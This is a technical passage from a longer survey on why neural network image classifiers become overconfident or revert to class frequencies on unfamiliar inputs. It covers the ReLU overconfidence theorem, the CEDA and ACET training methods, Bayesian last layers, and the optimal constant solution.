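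Lapuschkin and colleagues computed how much each pixel contributed to the aeroplane score, then grouped the maps of these contributions by similarity. In one group, the top and bottom strips of the photographs contributed strongly. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by eye.

To check this, they changed the filler. All the alternatives lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, a uniform random colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour. Mirroring the picture or cropping it to a square also lowered the score, but these methods change more than the colour of the strips, because mirroring can repeat clouds and cropping removes part of the photograph.

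Noise also lowered the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes, while strips of a suitable plain colour raised it. The increase was larger with strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, which matches where the sky strips had been in the training images. The researchers warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky could cause many false reports of aeroplanes.

These results are averages of the network's raw score, so they don't show how often the filler changed a final decision. The researchers also found that the network did not depend mainly on the strips to recognise aeroplanes. But here the cue is easy to name, its origin in the training data is known, and changing it moves the score in the expected direction. Nobody had to search for pixels that happened to raise the score, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of how the network responds to inputs that training did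 not constrain.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

As with the errors on unusual poses, agreement between separately trained networks helps to distinguish a real pattern in the dataset from an accident of training. The networks are likely to learn the same real pattern, but an accident depends on details such as the random starting weights, so a second network should agree with the first only about as often as expected by chance.

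The sky cue passes this test in one respect. Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained an older, non-neural type of classifier on the same photographs. Its aeroplane score responded strongly to plain backgrounds too, especially in the top half of the picture.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their regular patterns on a second network, and Carter and colleagues did the same with their fragments. More recently, Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, took photographs that a network classified correctly and distorted them heavily, while adjusting the pixels so that the network's label stayed the same. ResNet-18's confidence remained at about 100 per cent even when its CIFAR-10 pictures had become coloured noise.

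| Pictures made using the first network | Second network | Share given the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns, MNIST | Same design, different starting weights | 46.0% |
| Regular patterns, ImageNet | Same design, different starting weights | 64.4% |
| Regular patterns, ImageNet | Different design | 17.3% to 20.7% |
| 5% fragments, CIFAR-10 | Same design, trained separately | 25.8% |
| 5% fragments, CIFAR-10 | Different design | 27.5% to 29.2% |
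| Distorted images, MNIST | Different design | About 97% |
| Distorted images, CIFAR-10 | Different design | About 36% |
| Distorted images, ImageNet photographs | Different design | About 10%, falling to 0% with more distortion |

(The fragment figures count correct labels, which the first network gave 94.8 per cent of the time.)

The two networks gave the same label to 64.4 per cent of the regular ImageNet patterns. This is far above chance and suggests that both learned some of the same features from the dataset, such as the orange and blue of the "starfish". When they agreed, though, the network used in the search was the more confident one 96.6 per cent of the time. The dataset seems to explain much of the choice of label, while the search adds confidence by exploiting peculiarities of one network.

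The CIFAR-10 fragments look much more like accidents. The second ResNet-18 differed from the first only in its training run, yet it was right on only about a quarter of the fragments, not far above the volunteers' 19.2 per cent. Carter and colleagues suggest instead that CIFAR-10 contains many valid patterns and that each network learns a different selection of them. The low agreement between the networks does not rule this out. On either explanation, the training data do not determine the answer for a given fragment, even though the network's prediction is confident.

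Borji's results also depend on how much of the original image remains after distortion. He suggests that the distorted digits keep the structure that defines their class, which would explain why a second network still recognizes them. In the distorted ImageNet photographs, the remaining signal is mostly specific to the network that guided the distortion. The regular patterns may have transferred better because a function that draws large, repeated shapes cannot adjust each pixel separately to suit one network.

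Averaging the outputs of several networks should help where their errors differ. Carter and colleagues found that such ensembles needed larger fragments than single networks to reach the same confidence. They got a similar effect by randomly setting a fifth of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. This lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent but raised it on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent.

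Several networks can assign the same meaningless pattern to the same class, so averaging their predictions does not prevent confident errors. Nguyen and colleagues searched for such patterns using the averaged predictions of three ImageNet networks with different designs, and found patterns with at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

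## A proof that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data

Nguyen and colleagues needed thousands of search steps to find a meaningless pattern that a network would classify with high confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that such inputs are easy to find for a ReLU network if the input values can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes the network give some class a confidence as close to 1 as you like. The proof uses the way ReLU divides the input space into regions and how softmax behaves as the gaps between logits keep growing.

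### How ReLU units create linear regions

Each ReLU unit is in one of two states: it either copies its sum or outputs 0. For as long as every unit in the network keeps its state, all the layers together amount to a single linear operation plus some constants. The logits are then

f(x) = Vx + a

where x is the list of input values, V is a matrix with one row of weights for each class, and a contains one constant for each class. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections in a ResNet are already linear. Max pooling adds more states but is linear as long as it keeps picking the same value.

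A linear region is the set of all inputs that produce the same combination of unit states. Given the states of the earlier layers, a unit switches state at a flat boundary, so each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. These polytopes are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. A network with N units has at most 2^N combinations of states, so the number of regions is finite, although it can be very large.

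For example, suppose a network has one input x and two classes, with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x). It has two regions, and the rows of V are 1 and 0 for positive x, and 0 and −1 for negative x.

### Following a straight line away from the data

Multiplying an image x by a growing number α moves it along a ray away from the origin, which is the all-black image. Because the training set is finite, the scaled image eventually gets far from every training image. The ray crosses from one linear region into another, but it can never return to a region it has left, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

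In this last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V and v_k·x is the weighted sum of the input values. If k is the class with the largest v_k·x, its softmax probability is

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k} exp(α(v_l − v_k)·x + a_l − a_k))

For every other class l, (v_l − v_k)·x is negative. As α grows, α(v_l − v_k)·x outweighs the constants, so each exponential shrinks towards 0 and p_k approaches 1.

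The theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then, for almost every input x, there is a class k whose predicted probability at αx tends to 1 as α tends to infinity. The exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie for the largest v_k·x, and these have zero volume.

The condition on the rows excludes regions where the gap between two logits stays constant. If the second logit in the small example were always 0 instead of max(0, −x), both rows would be 0 for negative x, and the confidence would stay at 0.5 at any distance. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output is constant, but they don't prove this. Training a network to have identical rows in all the outer regions would be one way to escape the theorem, but they say nobody knows how to do it.

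With the original logits, the small example has a confidence of 0.731 at x = 1, 0.953 at x = 3 and 0.99995 at x = 10, even if all its training data lay between −1 and 1. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at x = 10 to 0.731, but it reaches 0.99995 again at x = 100. Any fixed temperature only changes how far away this happens, so a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will still accept inputs that are far enough away.

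The theorem is only about confidence, so it cannot be used to determine which class the network will predict, or whether a second network trained on the same data would predict the same one.

### A classifier that becomes uncertain with distance

Other kinds of classifier behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares an input with stored training examples and gives each one an influence that fades with distance. Its logit for class k is

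f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where x_l is the l-th training example, α_kl is its weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from every example, all the exponentials are close to 0, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, K the number of classes, and α the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

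r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With 10 classes, ε = 0.01, α = 10 and γ = 1, the right-hand side is log(10/0.0953) ≈ 4.65. Every class therefore has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance beyond 2.16. Weights ten times as large would increase this distance only to 2.64, because α is inside a logarithm.

High confidence far from the data is therefore a property of ReLU networks, not of classifiers in general. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar guarantee for some class of neural networks as an important open problem.

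### Pixel values have an upper limit

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. If they run from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.5 reaches the maximum at α = 2, and beyond that αx is no longer an image. Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

They tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Scaling by any of these factors usually pushes some pixel values above 1, the maximum allowed in a valid image. The researchers then reduced every value above 1 to 1, and the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on between 98.7 and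 99.9 per cent of the images.

At a factor of 8.1, every value above about 0.12 becomes 1, which is roughly 88 per cent of the values in such an image. The result is mostly white with scattered specks of colour. Reducing the larger values to 1 takes the image off the ray, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The experiment shows that scaling can still cause confident errors on valid images, but these images are so odd that the result is only weak evidence about photographs of unfamiliar objects.

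### Training a network to be unsure about noise

Since no adjustment of the softmax can remove the problem, Hein and colleagues changed how the network is trained. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images. Some are training images with shuffled pixels and others are purely random. The researchers blur both kinds and restore their contrast. For each noise image, the training loss includes the logarithm of the network's highest class probability. With ten classes, this term is about −0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and falls to −2.30 when the probabilities are equal, so training pushes the network towards equal probabilities.

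A network could learn to be unsure about these noise images but remain confident about others very close to them. The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore takes each noise image and looks, in 40 small steps, for the version that makes the network most confident, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.3. It then trains the network to be unsure about the version it finds.

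The researchers compared both methods with plain training. Adversarial noise in the table is noise that they altered in the same way as ACET does, but with 200 steps instead of 40. The figures are mean confidences:

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
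| MNIST | Noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MNIST | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |
| SVHN | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
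| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The plain CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images. It was less confident about unfamiliar images, as networks often are, but its confidence was still far above the 0.1 that an even spread across the ten classes would give. CEDA corrected the overconfidence on the type of noise used in its training but, except on MNIST, left it almost unchanged on adversarial noise. ACET corrected it on both. Test errors hardly changed, and the CIFAR-10 network's error fell from 8.87 to 8.44 per cent with ACET.

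Neither method made the CIFAR-10 network less confident on CIFAR-100 images or images of classrooms. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on unfamiliar images whose structure is similar to that of the training images. Both methods train the network on noise, and a photograph of an unknown animal looks much more like a CIFAR-10 image than like blurred noise.

The theorem still applies with ACET, because ACET doesn't change the network's architecture. With ACET, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15 on MNIST and from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After the researchers returned the scaled noise to the permitted range of pixel values, the share of noise images with confidence above 95 per cent was 0 on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 50.2 per cent on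 SVHN.

More recently, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, measured both methods again on a ResNet-18 and proposed their own. They compress the training images into short codes, divide the space of codes into cells, and look for neighbouring cells whose codes point in very different directions. Blending the codes from two such cells and turning the result back into an image gives a picture with features of more than one class. The network then trains on these ambiguous pictures with equal probabilities as the target. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

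| | Plain | CEDA | ACET | Ambiguous pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 5.79% | 8.55% | 6.87% | 7.52% |
| Mean confidence on SVHN | 84.22% | 71.62% | 82.16% | 13.18% |
| Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 | 85.98% | 80.18% | 82.36% | 64.79% |
| Mean confidence on classrooms | 77.18% | 60.70% | 65.15% | 30.36% |
| Mean confidence on adversarial noise | 98.90% | 43.04% | 10.00% | 26.42% |

ACET again removed the confidence on adversarial noise. But its large improvement on SVHN in the original experiments, from 0.800 to 0.263, almost disappeared. Both older methods also now increased the test error. Their effect on unfamiliar photographs evidently depends a lot on the details of training. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, CEDA and ACET changed the mean confidence on each of five unfamiliar image collections by less than 1.2 percentage points.

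The ambiguous pictures lowered ImageNet confidence on those collections by between 2.6 and 8.9 points, but they raised mean confidence on ordinary ImageNet images from 79.70 to 88.93 per cent, while accuracy fell from 76.13 to 73.57 per cent. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 15 points, yet Tang and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 2.71 per cent. If both figures come from the same images, they can't both be right, because expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

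The comparison also includes a noise-based version of a method by Meinke and Hein that provably lowers a network's confidence far from its training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced confidence on uniform noise and adversarial noise to 10.00 per cent, the lowest possible value, but confidence on CIFAR-100 images was still 75.95 per cent. A guarantee about distant inputs does little to lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training images.

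### Averaging over many possible weights

Another repair is to keep the trained network but turn it into a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that this limits a two-class classifier's confidence far from the training data, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

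They assume that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the usual bell curve, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The layers before the last one turn an input into a list of features φ. A standard approximation then gives the confidence as σ(|z|), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the two-class version of softmax and

z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The term φᵀΣφ is the variance of the logit. Along a ray, the average logit μ·φ eventually grows in proportion to the distance. The variance grows with the square of the distance, so its square root grows in proportion too, and the fraction settles at a constant. The theorem bounds the limit of the confidence by

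σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min))

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain.

In the small example, the difference between the two logits is x, so the network is equivalent to a single logit with a weight of 1. Suppose the weight instead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At x = 10, the approximate confidence is then 0.829 instead of 0.99995, and it never exceeds 0.832. Far from the data, each network drawn from this distribution assigns a probability near 1 to one class, but about 84 per cent of the networks have a positive weight and predict the first class, while the rest predict the second. Averaging their probabilities for the first class therefore gives about 0.84, close to the approximate limit of 0.832.

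A limit below 1 can still be too close to 1 to be useful. With a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all the networks agree and the limit is about 0.9999999. The same three researchers address this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) by adding a second source of variance. It is equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units that switch on one after another as the input moves outwards. This added variance is negligible near the data but grows with the cube of the distance, so it eventually outgrows the average logit.

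Adding a variance of x³/3 to the small example, as their formula gives for a single input with the scale set to 1, shows the difference:

| x | Fixed weight | Gaussian weight | Gaussian weight with cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.804 | 0.742 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.568 |

The last column falls towards 0.5 as x grows. The second paper proves that confidence becomes uniform in this way for any number of classes. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values and relies on an approximation like the one above.

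The first paper's theorem covers only two classes, but it also tested networks with ten or more. The researchers used a Laplace approximation, which takes the trained weights as the mean and estimates the covariance from how sharply the training loss rises around them, so it needs no retraining. They multiplied noise images by 2,000 and measured mean confidence:

| Training set | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | All layers Bayesian |
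|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

Treating only the last layer as Bayesian worked very well on three of the datasets but failed on MNIST. The test also favours the method somewhat, because the researchers had chosen the width of the distribution partly to lower confidence on unscaled noise of the same kind. The effect was smaller on real images. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 62.5 to 45.9 per cent on SVHN and from 97.1 to 92.8 per cent on its own test images. Confidence on ordinary test images fell further in the two-class experiments, from a mean of 99.9 to 79.4 per cent for a pair of MNIST digits that networks tend to confuse.

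### Uncertainty scores that stop changing

If averaging over networks helps, measuring how much they disagree might identify inputs far from the training data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) examined four common measures of uncertainty: confidence itself, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction (how evenly it spreads over the classes), and mutual information, which is high only where the networks disagree. Their analysis covers both ensembles of separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units.

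Their theorem covers the case where a single input value is scaled without limit and the others stay unchanged. It assumes that, in the last region each network reaches, the matrix V has no zero entries, so every input value affects every logit. All four measures then converge to fixed values, so an input a million times beyond the training range gets practically the same score as one a thousand times beyond it.

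The paper's title also claims that such methods fail at reliable detection of OOD inputs, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. An uncertainty score that becomes fixed far from the data can still be high. If two networks each assign a probability of 1 to a different class for inputs far from the data, their average is 0.5 for both classes, and all four measures indicate strong uncertainty however far the input moves. The measures fail when the networks agree, because distance alone then never makes them indicate high uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà accept that diverse ensembles could in theory succeed, and leave open how the final score depends on that diversity.

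Their experiments used a synthetic dataset with two input values and two crescent-shaped classes. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had wide, open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble trained to keep its members different. The assumption about zero entries held for most inputs, though about 6.3 per cent of the plotted points in one example violated it. For images, the theorem has the same limitation as the original one, because pixel values are bounded.

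Methods that measure distance or density directly avoid this overconfidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a study of how cells respond to interventions, explains that *Natural Posterior Network* models estimate how common an input's features are among the training data. Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow without bound, so this density tends to 0 for almost every input, provided that the rows of the last region's matrix are linearly independent and the density function has bounded derivatives. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) draws a box around the activations that a set of points produces. If the first layer's weight matrix has full rank, the inputs whose activations fall inside the box fill only a bounded part of the input space, so every ray eventually leaves that part.

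### Smooth units and inputs without a limit

The original theorem does not apply to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many newer networks use. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. A GELU unit's output approaches a rising straight line for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative ones, so one might expect a GELU network to level off in one direction.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3, then tested them far outside that range. At x = 200 and x = −200, a GELU network with 64 hidden units returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct answer is 40,000 in both cases. Its output kept growing on both sides, but along a straight line. Units with positive input weights produce the growth at large positive x, and units with negative input weights produce it at large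 negative x. Of 15 networks of various sizes, 14 had outputs that grew without limit in both directions.

These networks had one input, one hidden layer and no softmax, so the result does not prove anything about image classifiers. It does suggest that GELU logits also grow roughly linearly far from the data, and in the ReLU proof this growth drives confidence towards 1. Rocha and colleagues add that linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. For example, a ReLU network trained to compute the absolute value |x| can be right at any distance if its training examples include the corner at 0.

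The assumption of unlimited inputs is more natural when one of the inputs is time. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) use a person's brain scan, its date, and earlier scans and scores to predict whether the person will be cognitively normal, be mildly impaired or have Alzheimer's disease. They prove that ReLU classifiers, including those that adapt to each person's history, become overconfident when the date lies far beyond the training period.

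Like Kristiadi and colleagues, they use a Bayesian last layer to remedy this. They trained it on scans from 2005 to 2008, tested it on scans from 2016 onwards, and report substantially better long-term predictions than with fixed weights. The later test sets are small, though, with 92 observations of 42 people up to 2022 and 11 observations of 11 people after that.

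## Experiments in which predictions fall back to the class frequencies

An unfamiliar image is seldom a familiar one made many times brighter. More often it is blurred or noisy, or shows a known object in an unusual style. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images change in these ways, a network's predictions often move towards one constant answer instead of becoming more confident. That answer is close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the training loss if the network has to give it for every input:

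f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

Here y_1 to y_N are the training labels, and the loss L is the penalty for giving the output f when the correct answer is y_i. The formula does not use the images.

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. With this loss, the optimal constant solution is to predict the class frequencies of the training set. For CIFAR-10, which has equally many pictures of each of its ten classes, this means a probability of 0.1 for every class.

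The researchers trained networks with two other losses. Some networks predicted a number, such as a person's age, by giving the mean and spread of a bell curve. Their constant is the mean and spread of all the training labels. Others predicted the reward for each action, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the constant is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining.

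These extra losses help rule out the simpler explanation that networks tend to produce smaller outputs on unfamiliar images. If all the logits of a classifier shrink to 0, softmax gives every class the same probability, which is also the optimal constant solution when the classes are balanced. Smaller outputs would then look the same as a return to the class frequencies. But they would not move a predicted reward towards −3.5 or explain why the networks that predicted a bell curve gave a wider one on unfamiliar images.

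### Eight datasets and two measures of distance

Kang and colleagues studied covariate shifts, in which the inputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. They trained networks on eight datasets:

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes with artificial corruptions | ResNet-20 |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Sketches and other artistic renditions | ResNet-50 |
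| OfficeHome (product pictures) | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet-50 |
| Living-17 and Non-living-26 | Different subclasses of the same classes | ResNet-18 |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images of patients from other countries | ResNet-34 |
| UTKFace | Blurred faces | VGG-style network |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT, a text transformer |

Each set of test images was scored for unfamiliarity by training a simple linear classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The classifier used features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The score is the average probability that the classifier gives to the set each image came from. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

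Images can have a high score without being difficult for the network. For example, if a test set contained only the red cars from a varied training set, the linear classifier could easily separate the two sets by colour, although the network would have no trouble with red cars. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

For classifiers, they measured the distance from a prediction p to the constant q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

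D(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

Suppose there are ten balanced classes and the network gives one of them a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the others. The divergence is then about 2.22. It falls to about 0.15 if the top probability is 0.3, and to 0 if all ten probabilities are equal. The researchers used the same measure for the bell curves and the mean squared difference for the rewards.

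Each network was trained five times. As the unfamiliarity score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant, and this held fairly consistently across the three losses and for both images and text.

The table provides little evidence about transformers, because the text model is the only one it includes. That model's unfamiliar test set contained only reviews it had misclassified, which the researchers selected to make the shift larger. Networks often respond less strongly to examples they get wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018), for instance, reported much shorter output vectors for misclassified examples than for correctly classified ones. This selection alone may therefore have moved the average towards the constant.

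The researchers also illustrated the effect with rotated images of the digit 6 and increasingly noisy pictures of cars, and in both cases the average prediction approached the class frequencies. Such an average can be misleading. If half the images get 0.99 for one class and half get 0.99 for another, the average looks uncertain although every prediction is confident. The main experiments avoid this by calculating a distance for each image before averaging.

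Predictions can move towards the class frequencies without reaching them. The plain CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested was less confident on noise than on CIFAR-10 test images, but still far more confident than the 0.1 that the class frequencies would give.

### Why unfamiliar features shrink

Let φ be the vector of features that enters a layer and W the layer's weight matrix. The size of the product Wφ depends on the direction of φ as well as its length. For example, if a unit has the weights (1, 0), the features (3, 1) give a product of 3 and the features (1, 3) give a product of 1, although both vectors have the same length.

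Kang and colleagues propose that training images produce features like the first list, which line up with the weights, and that unfamiliar images produce features more like the second. To test this, they measured the share of the features' squared length that lay in the directions to which a layer's weight matrix responds most strongly. In the example, the share is 9/10 for the first list and 1/10 for the second. In a four-layer network trained on MNIST, the share fell as they rotated the digits further, and in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell as they added more noise to the images.

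Poorly aligned features shrink as they pass through the network. If the product is half its usual size at each of three layers, an eighth of the signal is left. The researchers compared the average squared length of Wφ on unfamiliar and ordinary images. In the later layers, the average became consistently smaller as the images became less familiar, and the effect grew from layer to layer. They found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

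Once Wφ is small, the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. To isolate their effect, Kang and colleagues set the features entering one of the last layers to 0 and ran the rest of the network. The output was close to the optimal constant solution, both in classifiers and in networks that predicted rewards.

The biases may hold this answer because of how training begins. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, linear networks with biases learn the optimal constant solution before they learn to distinguish inputs. The researchers observed the same early phase in convolutional networks. However, convolutional networks without biases also went through it when trained on ordinary MNIST digits. The phase disappeared when the researchers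 placed each class of digit in a separate part of a larger image, so that different classes no longer overlapped. Features that the images share can therefore have the same effect as a bias early in training. The study does not show that the early solution survives in the biases of a fully trained network.

### What the theorem for simplified networks assumes

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified case mathematically. They considered ReLU networks without biases that sort inputs of length at most 1 into two classes, labelled −1 and 1. They assumed that training uses infinitely small steps and an exponential loss, and that it reaches the best possible solution. They also assumed that the trained network is deeper and wider than another network that already fits the training data.

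Under these conditions, each weight matrix comes close to responding to a single direction. Suppose that at some layer, the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average length of at most ε along that direction. The theorem then says that the average size of the network's output is, up to a constant factor, at most

C_0(ε + C_2^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C_0 and C_2 are constants.

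The researchers hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction, and their measurements of alignment support this, but the theorem does not prove it. The bound is also too loose to guarantee that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller outputs than familiar ones, because its second term approaches 1 as L grows and the training examples only need to reach an output of size 1. A tighter expression earlier in the proof does shrink to 0 with depth.

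A separate result covers the same kind of network with one bias added at the end. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If six of these examples have the label 1 and four have −1, the sum is 2 and the bias favours the class labelled 1. The bias approximates the optimal constant solution only under the result's assumption that the classes are mixed in roughly the same proportions near the boundary as in the whole training set.

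### Scaling an image and changing its content

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input grows without limit, but in the experiments here, confidence fell on unfamiliar images. A network without biases shows how both can be true.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 5 multiplies every sum in the first layer by 5. ReLU preserves this factor because max(0, 5t) = 5 max(0, t). The later layers preserve it too, so the logits are also 5 times as large. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 1, the confidence is 0.731. After the scaling, the logits differ by 5 and the confidence is 0.993.

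If the image keeps its overall brightness but its content changes, its features may line up poorly with the weights and shrink to a tenth of their usual size. The gap between the logits then falls from 1 to 0.1, and the confidence drops to 0.525.

| Change to the input | Gap between logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.731 |
| Five times as large | 5 | 0.993 |
| New content, features a tenth as large | 0.1 | 0.525 |
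| New content, then fifty times as large | 5 | 0.993 |

The last row shows that the theorem still holds when alignment is poor, but the input has to be scaled up further before the network becomes confident. A factor of fifty would usually push pixel values past their maximum. The theorem of Kang and colleagues excludes such scaling because it limits the length of every input to 1.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* supports the part of this account about scaling. It found that fully connected ReLU networks quickly become linear along any straight line from the origin. The two results thus describe different ways an input can differ from the training data, and a single measure of "distance" would not distinguish them.

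Rocha and colleagues also regard both results as correct in their own settings. They attribute the difference partly to softmax, whose outputs are bounded, and to normalisation layers, which keep features bounded. Softmax alone cannot explain the difference, because the proof by Hein and colleagues also uses softmax, and the confidence there still approaches 1. Normalisation does not seem to be necessary, because Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation.

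Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's features to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying them all by 5 beforehand has almost no effect on the result. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. They proved that a single normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every input. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for at least one training set.

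They also trained small networks with one input value, using five seeds for each design. Beyond the training data, the outputs continued in a straight line in networks without layer normalisation but soon levelled off in networks with it. An output can level off far from the optimal constant solution, however. For example, if the gap between two logits settles at 5, the confidence stays at 0.993 however far the input moves.

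### Images that move predictions away from the constant

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions in an appendix. The first is an MNIST classifier tested on adversarial images, made by changing the pixels of ordinary digits in the direction that increased the loss. These images were less like the training data than the test digits were, but the classifier's predictions on them were further from the class frequencies. The features were also larger than usual at every layer, perhaps because changing the pixels this way aligned the features more closely with the weights.

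The second exception, which involved no search for errors, came from networks that estimated a person's age from a photograph. Their predictions moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme values over the picture. The predicted age rose with the amount of noise. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they did not test this.

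The features in the age networks also shrank with blur and grew with impulse noise. Both exceptions therefore fit the proposed mechanism, because predictions failed to approach the constant in the same cases where the features failed to shrink. They also show that the unfamiliarity score is not enough to tell whether the features will shrink, which depends on whether the new content activates patterns the network has learned.

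The "starfish" and "baseball" patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved probably belong with these exceptions, because they repeated colours and parts that a network associates with a class. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) says that unseen images usually produce shorter feature vectors, because training pushes the network towards long ones for training images, but that unrecognisable or adversarial pictures can still activate the filters.

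### A constant answer can be confident

*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, a 2023 workshop version of the same work, described this behaviour as cautious. That description fits a classifier with many balanced classes, but not one with a very common class.

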